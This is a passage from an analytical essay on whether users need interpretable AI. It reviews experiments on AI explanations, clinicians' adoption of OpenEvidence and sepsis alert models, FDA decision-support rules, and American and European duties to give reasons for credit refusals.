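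Each condition used a different recording, and the model happened to do worse on both recordings with explanations. Dividing the teams' scores by the model's therefore makes the teams that got explanations look better. The adjustment is fair if those recordings were harder for everyone, but one recording per condition is too few to tell whether they were.

Seven of the eight scorers were willing to adopt the system with minor or no changes. But Kraft and colleagues concluded from the consensus standard that scorers, on average, could not reliably tell the system's correct suggestions from its incorrect ones. Willingness to adopt a tool is therefore weak evidence that its users can judge its advice.

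### Earlier results and pooled estimates

The pattern predates current language models. Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission test questions with AI help. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong, and did not improve their results over advice alone.

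*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, and whether the AI provided explanations made no significant difference. Because this average covers many tasks, explanations may have helped a great deal in some and done harm in others.

A newer meta-analysis, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), examines whether participants were told how well they were doing. It lists only ten studies that gave such feedback during the main task. People who never find out whether the advice was right have little chance to learn when to trust it. Most experiments may therefore underestimate what a clinician could learn from using a tool for months and seeing what happens to patients, though clinicians don't always find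 out the outcome either.

### Explanations that make advice cheap to check

One account of these mixed results is that an explanation helps when it makes checking the advice much easier than solving the problem from scratch. Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Finding the factors of a large number takes a lot of work, for example, but anyone can multiply two proposed factors together.

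A person deciding whether to check a piece of advice can weigh four things: the chance q that the advice is wrong, the chance d that a check would reveal this, the loss L from acting on wrong advice, and the cost c of checking. Checking is worthwhile when

q × d × L > c

An explanation can reduce the effort of checking (c) by pointing to the relevant line in a patient's record, or raise the chance that a check catches an error (d) by exposing a step that doesn't follow. But if it makes the advice sound more authoritative, it also lowers the person's estimate of the chance that the advice is wrong (q), which makes them less likely to check at all.

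Heat maps do badly by this measure. As Chanda and colleagues argued in their first study, a highlighted region shows where a model found something but not what it found there. The dermatologist still has to read the image. One who sees a suspicious feature in the region will tend to assume the model used it, and one who sees nothing suspicious can't tell what went wrong.

The best support for the account comes from a second task by Cohen and colleagues, who gave 80 people ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with an AI that was right on six of them. Each form of help went to 20 people.

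| Help | Correct answers | Right advice followed | AI's errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer alone | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| With the AI's probabilities for each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| With an explanation by a human expert | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| With an explanation by the AI | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Persuasion alone could not have produced the result in the last row, because people who simply deferred more to the AI would have corrected fewer of its errors. Readers can check a written argument about a logic question against the question itself, but with the visual puzzles they still have to find the pattern. Cohen and colleagues compared forms of help on those puzzles in a separate group of 100 people. Participants with written explanations corrected only 16.2% of the AI's errors, the lowest rate of any form of help, although the differences fell just short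 of statistical significance.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the task, because the quality of the explanations may also have differed. ChatGPT-5 wrote the explanations for the logic questions, and an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote those for the puzzles. Even with the best help, participants left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

The human experts' explanations in this experiment were arguments about the question and contained no information about how the AI had reached its answer. A person checking a single piece of advice needs a good argument about the case, and it doesn't matter much whether the model followed the same argument. An experiment can therefore show that explanations improve decisions without showing that anyone understood the model.

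*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) adds that the explanation must also contain something the person didn't already know. It reanalyses two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to detect deceptive texts, and all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions. In the other, where people judged the sentiment of texts, the explanations offered little useful information beyond what people already had and improved decisions very little.

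### Explanations that persuade

On a rival account, explanations mainly make people more willing to agree with the AI. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested this by varying how persuasive the explanations were. Among people who saw only the AI's prediction, 24 of 80 were more accurate than the AI. The proportion was similar with neutral explanations and lower with explanations written to persuade. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that persuasive writing discourages people from overruling the AI when their own judgment is better.

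In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that step-by-step reasoning is especially risky because it resembles human thought and encourages people to treat the model as an expert. They also point to evidence that the displayed steps don't always match the process that produced the answer. They recommend actively discouraging people from asking models for reasons, but they ran no experiment to test this. In the LSAT study, readers corrected more errors with the AI's reasoning than without it, which counts against such a broad recommendation.

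He and colleagues tested persuasion more directly by giving their clinicians false explanations without telling them. In ten cases they kept the recommended insulin dose but shuffled the reasons, so that the factors no longer matched their stated effects. Experts confirmed that the shuffled explanations made no medical sense. The benefit of the explanations shrank and in some cases reversed, most of all for junior clinicians.

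The shuffled explanations worked less well than the real ones, so the clinicians were paying some attention to the content and weren't persuaded equally by any explanation. But they did not simply ignore the nonsense and use the dose. The measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so it doesn't show how much the doses themselves got worse. The study also tested bad explanations of an unchanged model, whereas Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians deliberately biased models.

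Doctors who reviewed early versions of the real explanations in the insulin study objected to reasons that conflicted with medical knowledge, such as a rise in blood sugar that appeared to lower the recommended dose. He and colleagues then added constraints that ruled out such reasons, and the share of reasons that experts rated fully correct rose from 52.5% to 74.3%. But the constraints changed only the explanations, not the dosing model, so a revised explanation could hide a real fault in the model.

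### Novices and experts

A third account is that explanations help novices, who have more to learn from them, and do little for experts. In the insulin study, junior clinicians were significantly more accurate with the explained dose than alone, while senior clinicians' accuracy hardly changed. Kraft and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians also gained the most from explanations.

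Other studies don't fit this pattern. Spitzer and colleagues found broadly similar effects for more and less experienced radiologists, and specialists also did better with step-by-step reasoning than with no AI. In the AICare study, senior clinicians' accuracy rose from 56% to 80% while junior clinicians' fell from 73% to 60%. Neither change was significant, with five seniors and three juniors in the study. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) cites an experiment on predicting reoffending in which feature attributions worked better for people who already knew something about the subject.

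Expertise may matter because it affects how hard an explanation is to check. In screen recordings from the AICare study, senior clinicians inspected points on the risk curve about three and a half times as often as juniors and compared views about four times as often. One chief physician noticed that the written summary mentioned digestive disease in a patient whose record showed none. A novice may need the explanation more but be less able to spot its errors, which would explain why junior clinicians in the insulin study gained more from good explanations and lost more from bad ones. Since the recordings covered only three juniors, this remains a guess.

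### Showing how the model did on similar cases

People can also judge a model's advice by its record, without an explanation of how the model works. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 272 participants that compared five ways of communicating an AI's performance. Stating the AI's overall accuracy did not improve decisions, but showing how it had performed on similar past cases did, especially when the AI was confident and wrong.

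The difference makes sense because a model that is right 80% of the time overall may be right 95% of the time on common cases and 50% of the time on rare ones, and the overall figure gives a doctor no reason to treat the two differently. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), an earlier series of studies with 225 participants in three domains, similarly found that descriptions of how a model performed on particular groups of cases helped people correct its failures and follow it where it was more accurate.

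Participants in the 2026 experiment made better decisions without reporting that they understood the system any better. This result weakens the claim that experts need to see inside a model to use it well, and it supports comparing a model to a laboratory test that doctors rely on because of its record. But a new model has no record, and there may never be enough cases to establish one for rare kinds of patients.

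## Records of use in medicine: which models clinicians adopted

According to the argument from adoption, experts will reject models they cannot understand. American doctors' adoption of language models, which are among the hardest models to understand, is a large test of that prediction. In early 2026, 81% of nearly 1,700 physicians told the American Medical Association that they used AI at work, more than double the share in 2023 (O'Reilly, 2026, *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*). A later survey by Doximity, a professional network for doctors that offers its own AI tools, found that more than half of physicians use AI every day (Vaidya, 2026, *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*).

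These totals mix different uses. In the American Medical Association survey, 39% of physicians used AI to summarise research and standards of care, 30% to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 28% to document visits and billing codes. Only 17% used it to help with diagnosis. A doctor who has just seen a patient can tell whether a draft note is right without knowing how the software wrote it, so the 81% figure isn't evidence that doctors will take clinical advice from an opaque model.

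### OpenEvidence

OpenEvidence, a chatbot for clinicians, is a better test. It retrieves medical literature relevant to a question, and a language model writes an answer with links to the articles. The service is free to verified American clinicians and carries advertisements, many from drug companies.

In October 2026, Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues published the first large study of how clinicians use AI in JAMA. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) reports that the study covered questions from 952,008 clinicians, of whom 556,200 were physicians and most of the rest were nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* and Jeannot's *OpenEvidence* (2026) give further results.

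| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Monthly active users, January 2024 | 355 |
| Monthly active users, June 2026 | 703,265 |
| Questions over the whole period | about 271 million |
| Users who return from one month to the next | 90% |
| Share of questions about treatment and management (physicians) | 33.1% |
| Share of questions about diagnosis | 13.9% |
| Share of questions outside the clinician's own specialty | 35% to 88%, depending on specialty |

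Few of these clinicians were probably required to use the platform. Jena contrasted its growth with that of electronic health records, which spread slowly and only after government regulation. According to the Miami Herald's *Have a thorny medical question?*, a third of the 9,000 doctors at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, were already regular users when executives found out in a meeting with the company. Doctors who found opaque models unacceptable in principle could have declined to use the platform.

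The company's own figures are harder to accept. It has said that more than 40% of American physicians, or about 400,000, consult the platform daily. Physicians made up 58% of users in the JAMA study. If their share of monthly users was the same in June 2026, about 411,000 physicians used the platform at least once that month, and nearly all of them would have had to use it every day to match the company's figure. The company may define "daily" loosely.

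Patel and colleagues measured only use and did not check whether the answers were right, whether clinicians followed them or whether patients did better. Three of them work for OpenEvidence, and Jeannot notes that the JAMA Network, which publishes the journal, licenses content to the platform. These ties matter more for interpreting the growth than for the count of users. The study also covers only people who used the service. Some physicians may never have tried it because they could not see how it worked, and records of use cannot identify them.

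Physicians within ten years of graduation used the platform most relative to their share of the workforce, at 2.54 times the expected rate, followed by residents and fellows at 1.84 times. Younger doctors may be more comfortable with opaque software, or they may just have more questions.

### Whether cited sources are a form of interpretability

A defender of the argument from adoption could reply that OpenEvidence isn't opaque in the way that matters, because it cites its sources. Dr. Ben Long, a self-described AI sceptic in Mississippi, said in the Miami Herald story that he was reassured because the answers draw only on high-quality, peer-reviewed work. Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician interviewed in *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), prefers OpenEvidence to general chatbots partly because it provides references.

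Like the written explanations of the logic questions, citations let people check a language model's answer, but they do not show how the model reached it. The model could have misread an article, or favoured one article over a better one, and the reference list would not show this. A good source may give clinicians all the understanding they need to decide whether to act on a recommendation, but a source for one answer helps very little in finding out when the model tends to fail.

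For a full check, the reader has to establish that the article exists, supports the claim and applies to the patient, and that the model has not left out important opposing evidence.

OpenEvidence does well at citing real papers, which is the easiest part of sourcing an answer. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, gave it 150 standard prompts and examined all 4,979 citations it returned. They confirmed no fabricated citations and found attribution errors in three abstracts, but they did not test whether the references supported the platform's claims. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of 11 early evaluations, reports interpretation errors even where the citations were accurate. It also found that the platform often reinforced clinicians' decisions instead of changing them. The clinicians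 may already have been right, or they may have seen in the answers what they expected to find.

One way to make the second part easier is to show the exact passage that supports each claim. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tests how well language models can do this. A program confirms that each quotation is verbatim, and another language model judges whether it fully supports the claim. The paper also warns that readers often treat citations as proof, so merely including them can create a false sense of validation. According to Jeannot, an editorial published with the JAMA study similarly said that a reference does not guarantee that the software interpreted it correctly or that it applies to the patient.

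The third and fourth parts need medical knowledge, which is a problem when so many questions fall outside the clinician's specialty. Jeannot argues that doctors often consult the model where they are least able to judge its answer. Emergency doctors had the highest share of questions outside their specialty, at 88%, but that figure probably overstates the danger because they routinely treat every kind of complaint, including heart problems. The concern is more serious when a dermatologist asks about a heart drug.

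Outsiders who could make these checks for clinicians have had trouble getting access to OpenEvidence. UBC Wiki's *Open Evidence* quotes the medical librarian Michelle Kraft, who could not recommend the platform because she had no clinician's identification number and so could not assess its sources or the precision of its searches. According to Fierce Healthcare, OpenEvidence has since added a feature that grades the quality of the evidence behind its answers. These grades save clinicians time, but clinicians have to take the grades on trust too.

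Nobody seems to have published how often users open the cited articles. One general practitioner quoted by Sermo, a commercial network for physicians, described taking an extra step to verify answers "if I am suspicious." Checking only suspicious answers will miss plausible errors. Until researchers measure how often clinicians check answers and what errors they catch, the popularity of a tool with citations shows only that clinicians like having citations.

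Spichak describes a study in which Oermann and colleagues compared OpenEvidence and a rival clinical reference with general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The general models did better on two standard benchmarks and on 100 real clinical questions, for which physicians ranked the answers without knowing their source. OpenEvidence disputed the methods and accused the researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest, which they denied. OpenEvidence came out ahead in a later study, but the company had helped collect the data and paid the physician raters.

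In a 2025 survey of 1,000 physicians, 45% used OpenEvidence, nearly three times the share who used ChatGPT. If the general models really were more accurate, this would suggest that doctors value answers they can check over more accurate ones. But OpenEvidence is also free, designed for clinical questions and compliant with American patient-privacy law, any of which could explain the difference. Adam Rodman, a physician and researcher, told Spichak that he uses both kinds of tool. He looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes tricky cases to a general model for a second opinion, which suggests that citations matter most to him for simpler questions.

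### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Clinicians can decide for themselves whether to use a chatbot, but hospitals adopt predictive alerts in two stages. Managers first buy or build the system, and clinicians then respond to its warnings or ignore them. The two stages can have very different outcomes, as they have with alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which early treatment can save lives.

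Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, built a sepsis model into its product, and hundreds of American hospitals installed it. Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. This measure is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine and got 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021).

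| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and about seven of every eight alerts were false. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not already given timely antibiotics.

The Epic model was simple enough to inspect, but hospitals couldn't do so because Epic kept the details private. It was a penalised logistic regression, a weighted sum much like the child welfare model in Colorado, and a reader could have gone through its 80 or so variables one at a time. In 2021 the news site STAT reported that one of the inputs was whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics. If that is right, the model's predictions partly reflected what doctors already suspected. Consistent with this, a later study at Michigan found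 that the model did about as well as chance when researchers counted only predictions made before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

Hospitals thus widely adopted the model without understanding it or having independent evidence that it worked. Convenience is the most likely reason, since the model came with software they already owned. The case is evidence against the prediction that opaque models will go unused, but it is also a good reason to wish that the prediction were true.

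At Duke University Hospital, a team developed Sepsis Watch, a deep learning model that nobody could read directly, and began using it to monitor emergency patients in 2018. Team members Sendak, Elish and colleagues (2020) described the project in *"The Human Body Is a Black Box"* and argued against relying on interpretability alone to make such a tool accountable. They focused on defining the problem with the clinicians who would face it, building relationships with staff, leaving decisions to doctors and collecting feedback after launch.

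Sepsis Watch also put a person between the model and the doctor. Nurses from the hospital's rapid response team watched the risk scores on a tablet, reviewed the records of high-risk patients and phoned the emergency physician. Elish and Watkins (2020) found in *Repairing Innovation* that the nurses did a great deal of unplanned work to make this arrangement succeed. They had to learn when to call, how to raise the matter with a busy physician and how to connect a score to the patient's condition. The physician did get reasons to worry about the patient, but they came from the nurse's reading of the chart and did not have to match the model's calculation.

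Johns Hopkins researchers developed a third system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2022) found that clinicians at five hospitals evaluated 89% of the system's alerts and confirmed 38% of those as sepsis. These figures show that clinicians neither ignored the system nor automatically accepted its alerts.

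In a companion study, Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) examined 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before treatment. Adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician had confirmed within three hours. The study was not randomised, so clinicians may have responded sooner to clearer cases or on less chaotic shifts, and adjustment can remove only the differences that researchers measured.

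Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 20 clinicians who had used TREWS. Most understood little about machine learning. They said they came to trust the system by seeing it perform on their own patients, hearing that respected experts had endorsed and validated it, and finding that it fitted their work and left the decision to them. They saw it as a partner rather than a substitute for their judgment.

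The three systems suggest that people relied on different substitutes for understanding the model. TREWS users could observe its track record, Duke's physicians had colleagues who vouched for each warning, and Epic's customers already knew the supplier. Only the track record is direct evidence about the model. A colleague's endorsement is only as reliable as the colleague's own examination of the patient or the validation data, and a supplier's reputation for record-keeping is very weak evidence about its sepsis model. Adoption is a poor guide to quality because any of these substitutes can lead to it.

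These three projects are also well known, and the descriptions of two come largely from their developers. Hospitals seldom publish accounts of alerts that staff ignored and managers switched off, so the published record may understate how often clinicians reject models they find opaque.

### The American rule on independent review

American law gives software developers a reason to make their advice reviewable, whatever clinicians want. In 2016, through the 21st Century Cures Act, Congress exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

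1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from devices such as electrocardiographs.
2. It displays or analyses medical information about a patient or other medical information, such as guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

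Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021), in *Machine learning in medicine*, pointed out that the fourth condition does not specify whether a professional must understand the full inner workings of the model or only a partial account.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the rule, has since favoured the partial account. Its guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, most recently revised in January 2026, recommends that developers state the software's purpose, intended users and patients, and required inputs. They should also describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data they used to develop it and how they validated it. The software should show the patient-specific information behind a recommendation and flag relevant information that is missing or unusual. A developer could supply most of this for a neural network that nobody can interpret. Epic's customers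 would have learned about the antibiotic orders from a list of inputs.

Under the 2022 version, software generally had to offer a range of options to avoid device requirements. Under the 2026 revision, the FDA does not intend to enforce those requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

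The FDA does not accept that clinicians can independently review the basis of advice in an emergency, because they have to act at once. A sepsis alarm therefore falls outside the exemption even if its model is a short list of rules.

The law still allows opaque models. Software fails the exemption's fourth condition if clinicians can't check the basis for its recommendations. Its developer can then sell it by going through the FDA's review of devices, which examines evidence of safety and effectiveness.

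Yoon and colleagues note that the choice of model also affects who is responsible when something goes wrong. They imagine two hospitals where the same faulty model misdiagnoses a patient, who is then sent home. A physician who fully understood the model's reasoning and could have seen the flaw seems more to blame than one whose model was impossible to interpret. Courts have struggled with this question even for ordinary software. In a 2018 case that Yoon and colleagues discuss, a patient died after her doctor prescribed two weight-loss drugs that she should not have taken but that a decision-support program had recommended. The court first ruled for the doctor and the software company, partly because the medical expert against them knew too little about programming, but an appeals court overturned that ruling.

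This complicates the argument from adoption, which assumes that accountable experts want reasons. Physicians whose top regulatory priority is clear liability rules might prefer a model that they could not have been expected to second-guess. With an interpretable model, a doctor can cite the model's reasons as a defence if they are good, but can't claim to have been unable to see them if they are bad.

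### Whether validation is enough

London's *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) gives the best-known argument that doctors should not insist on understanding how a model works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still don't know for certain why lithium stabilises mood. They relied on evidence that the drugs helped. London concludes that choosing a less accurate model because it is simpler puts patients at risk, and that a blanket preference for simplicity, without assurance of an offsetting benefit, is "simply a lethal prejudice." Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard set out this argument and reply to it in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (2023).

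Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, extends the argument to machines. Doctors trust electrocardiographs without knowing how they work, and patients with a new pacemaker check their pulse by hand at first and gradually stop. On this view, trusting a model means predicting how it will behave, and the best evidence is its past behaviour under varied conditions. A person who can freely run the model on inputs they choose can gather that evidence without examining its internals. Shen allows that interpretability can help when data are scarce or when people cannot fully specify what they want from the model. Both conditions are common in hospitals about to install a model developed elsewhere.

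The comparison with drugs sets a higher standard than many medical models meet. Before doctors prescribe a drug, a trial has usually shown that patients who take it do better. Validating a model usually shows only that its predictions match recorded outcomes or experts' labels. Hatherley and colleagues stress this difference, arguing that a more accurate prediction helps a patient only if the people involved respond to it well. A drug's effect also tends to vary less between hospitals than a model's accuracy does, as hospitals using Epic's model found. London asked for validation, so a defender of his view could fairly say that the Epic model failed for lack of it.

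Opponents also argue that a doctor has to fit general advice to a particular patient. Yoon and colleagues distinguish why a treatment works from why a doctor is recommending it. Lithium's mechanism is poorly understood, but a psychiatrist can still explain why it suits a patient by pointing to their diagnosis, the failure of an earlier drug, and the state of their kidneys. An opaque model may not provide these reasons for its recommendation. A doctor who doesn't know whether the model's advice already accounts for kidney function cannot tell whether to adjust it.

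That is a strong reason to want more than a recommendation, but it doesn't require a readable model. A list of inputs would show the doctor whether the model had the kidney results, and a cited guideline could give the reason for the drug. Neither would show how much weight the model gave the kidney results, which matters when the patient's results are unusual and the validation data includes few similar patients.

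Hatherley and colleagues go further and argue that a less accurate but clearer model can lead to better outcomes, because clinicians may ignore or misuse an opaque one. Suppose a model is right in a share m of cases, clinicians follow it in a share f, and they are right in a share h when they use their own judgment instead. If whether they follow it has nothing to do with whether it is right, the share of correct decisions is

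f × m + (1 − f) × h

The invented figures below take clinicians who are right 75% of the time on their own.

| Model | Right (m) | Followed (f) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque, often ignored | 90% | 50% | 82.5% |
| Clear, usually followed | 86% | 90% | 84.9% |
| Opaque, usually followed | 90% | 90% | 88.5% |

The clearer model has an advantage only if clinicians are reluctant to use the opaque one. Hatherley and colleagues cite research on algorithm aversion, in which people reject a program's advice even after seeing it do well, especially when they are experts and the program seems opaque. The growth of OpenEvidence suggests that this reluctance is weaker than they expected, at least for a tool that gives references. The TREWS interviews suggest that experience and endorsement can overcome it. If so, a hospital could move from the first row to the third by building a track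 record, without giving up any accuracy.

Clarity could still make clinicians more selective, though the experiments on explanations found this only sometimes. Hatherley and colleagues doubt that post-hoc explanations can have this effect, so their case rests on models that are interpretable in themselves. They add that choosing such models may sacrifice less accuracy than London assumed, citing the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that simple models often match complex ones on structured data such as laboratory results. Where that holds, a hospital has little reason to accept an opaque model. Simple models are much less likely to match complex ones on free-text questions like those that clinicians send to OpenEvidence, because no short list of rules can answer them.

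The validation that London wanted is mostly missing for these language models. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a machine learning researcher at MIT, told Spichak that there is not enough evidence to claim that any such system improves patients' outcomes. Rodman replied that nobody expects a reference work to do that. This is a reasonable defence for looking up a dose, but more than half of the questions in the JAMA study were about clinical decisions, and Long now describes the app as "a consultant, a thought partner." Hundreds of thousands of clinicians came to rely on the app when they could not follow how it works and nobody had shown that it helps their patients, which neither London nor the defenders of interpretability would recommend.

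## Lending and banking: rules, tests and practice

American law requires lenders to give reasons to the people they turn down. If a model is so complex that a lender cannot work out those reasons, the lender cannot lawfully use it to refuse anyone, even if its staff trust it. American doctors, by contrast, can start using an opaque chatbot whenever they find it helpful. The argument from adoption therefore has legal backing in lending that it lacks in medicine. But the duty to give reasons does not necessarily require lenders to use an interpretable model.

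### The American duty to give reasons

The duty to explain credit refusals comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. A lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses a consumer, it must give either the principal reasons or notice of the right to ask for them. According to the rule's text, as quoted by a user of the forum BankersOnline, the lender cannot simply reply that the applicant missed the qualifying score.

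The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires a lender's reasons for denying credit to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored." A lender cannot leave out a principal reason because it looks odd. If it denies a loan because of a car's age, it must tell the applicant, even if the applicant can't see what the car has to do with repaying debt. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short.

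The rule therefore requires reasons that are faithful to the model, but they need not explain much to the applicant. A lender would break the rule by replacing a strange factor with a more sensible one to make the notice easier to accept. An applicant who reads "length of residence" still does not know how much it mattered or whether waiting a year would help.

In a 2022 circular, the CFPB stated explicitly that lenders owed applicants precise reasons even when they used black-box models, according to the summary in Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03*. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) told lenders using AI not to rely on the agency's sample checklist of reasons when the listed reasons were inaccurate. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, but the Act and the commentary still require accurate reasons.

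Regulation B changed on 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, none of them to the duty to give reasons. The CFPB removed the "effects test", which covered neutral-looking policies that disadvantage a protected group. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special-purpose credit programmes.

### From a scorecard to a list of reasons

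A scorecard awards points for each factor and adds them up. The CFPB commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons for a denial from a scorecard. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average and pick the factors where the applicant fell furthest below it. The first uses the average for applicants who just passed, and the second uses the average for all applicants.

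In this invented example, the pass mark is 160 and the applicant has 108 points.

| Factor | Applicant | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 48 | 8 | 64 | 24 |
| Share of credit limits in use | 20 | 44 | 24 | 50 | 30 |
| Length of credit history | 18 | 36 | 18 | 38 | 20 |
| Recent applications for credit | 30 | 34 | 4 | 34 | 4 |
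| Total | 108 | 162 | 54 | 186 | 78 |

If the lender gives two reasons, the first method produces credit in use and length of credit history, while the second produces credit in use and payment history. Even with a model that anyone can read, the "principal reasons" depend partly on whom the lender compares the applicant with.

The commentary also allows any other method that produces substantially similar results, which seems to permit SHAP. In a purely additive model, the SHAP value for a factor is the applicant's points for that factor minus the average in a comparison group. The table uses the same subtraction, so SHAP gives the same results as either method if the lender chooses the matching group.

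Reasons for a refusal become harder to assign when factors interact. Suppose a more complex model starts everyone at 100 points and refuses anyone below 60. It deducts 60 points from people who have both a high card balance and a new job, and nothing from people who have only one of these. An applicant with both scores 40, but would have scored 100 if their balance were low or they had been in the job longer. Each factor therefore seems to account for the whole 60-point loss. SHAP assigns 30 points to each factor when the comparison is someone with neither. An applicant who sees both factors on a notice may think they have to fix both, when fixing either would be enough.

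A real model may contain many such interactions, and there is no underlying scorecard to check the result against. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out a worse problem, which is that a separate explanation model can reproduce a black box's predictions while using different factors. Models that predict reoffending usually depend on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data Rudin has studied. An explanation model could therefore give race as the reason when the original model never used it. A lender that made this mistake would send applicants reasons its model had not used, which the commentary forbids, and the applicants would have no way to notice.

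### Supervisors' guidance on model risk

Bank supervisors have a separate interest in whether banks understand their models, because a bad model can lose a bank a lot of money. In April 2026, three federal agencies replaced the guidance that had shaped American practice since 2011 (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026).

The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the idea of "effective challenge", which means that experts independent enough to criticise a model and influential enough to get it changed should review it throughout its life. This is close to the argument from correction, but it doesn't depend on anyone reading the model. Reviewers may assess the theory behind the design of some models, while the agencies suggest that "interpretability measures" or comparison with other models may be more practical for others.

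The guidance is also weak. The agencies state that they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, although they may still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. They expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also exclude generative and agentic AI, so the guidance covers a neural network that scores loan applications but not a language model that reads the applicant's file and recommends a decision. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also rescinded 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models.

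The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners that uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), it covers credit decisions but creates no new expectations for banks. It allows banks to classify uses of AI by their potential consequences, how much the system can do on its own and how much human oversight it has, rather than by technical sophistication. A readable scorecard that decides mortgages could therefore deserve more scrutiny than an opaque model that sorts customer emails. The framework is not binding, but Schroeder (2026) notes in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* that banks typically follow such guidance closely.

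Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objects that the OCC's AI guidance ignores the risk of models rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that the group wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. Regulation B already gives refused consumers a right to reasons, so the audits could add more than the guarantee would. An auditor could test whether the reasons given to applicants match what the model did.

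From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data it used to deny them a loan, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). Applicants can find mistakes in this data without understanding the model, because they know their own debts and addresses better than the bank does. Mistakes are more likely when a model has many inputs. Rudin discusses a model for predicting reoffending that has more than 130. If 1% of entries contain a typing error, and the errors are independent, about 73% of completed forms will contain at least one.

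### Credit scores under European law

The leading European case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer known as CK a contract worth ten euros a month, after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (SmarterArticles, *The Hollow Explanation*, 2026). CK asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its assessment. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

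The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case, C-203/22, on 27 February 2025, holding that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Providing the algorithm or a description of every step in the calculation is not enough. A company that invokes trade secrets must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the competing interests.

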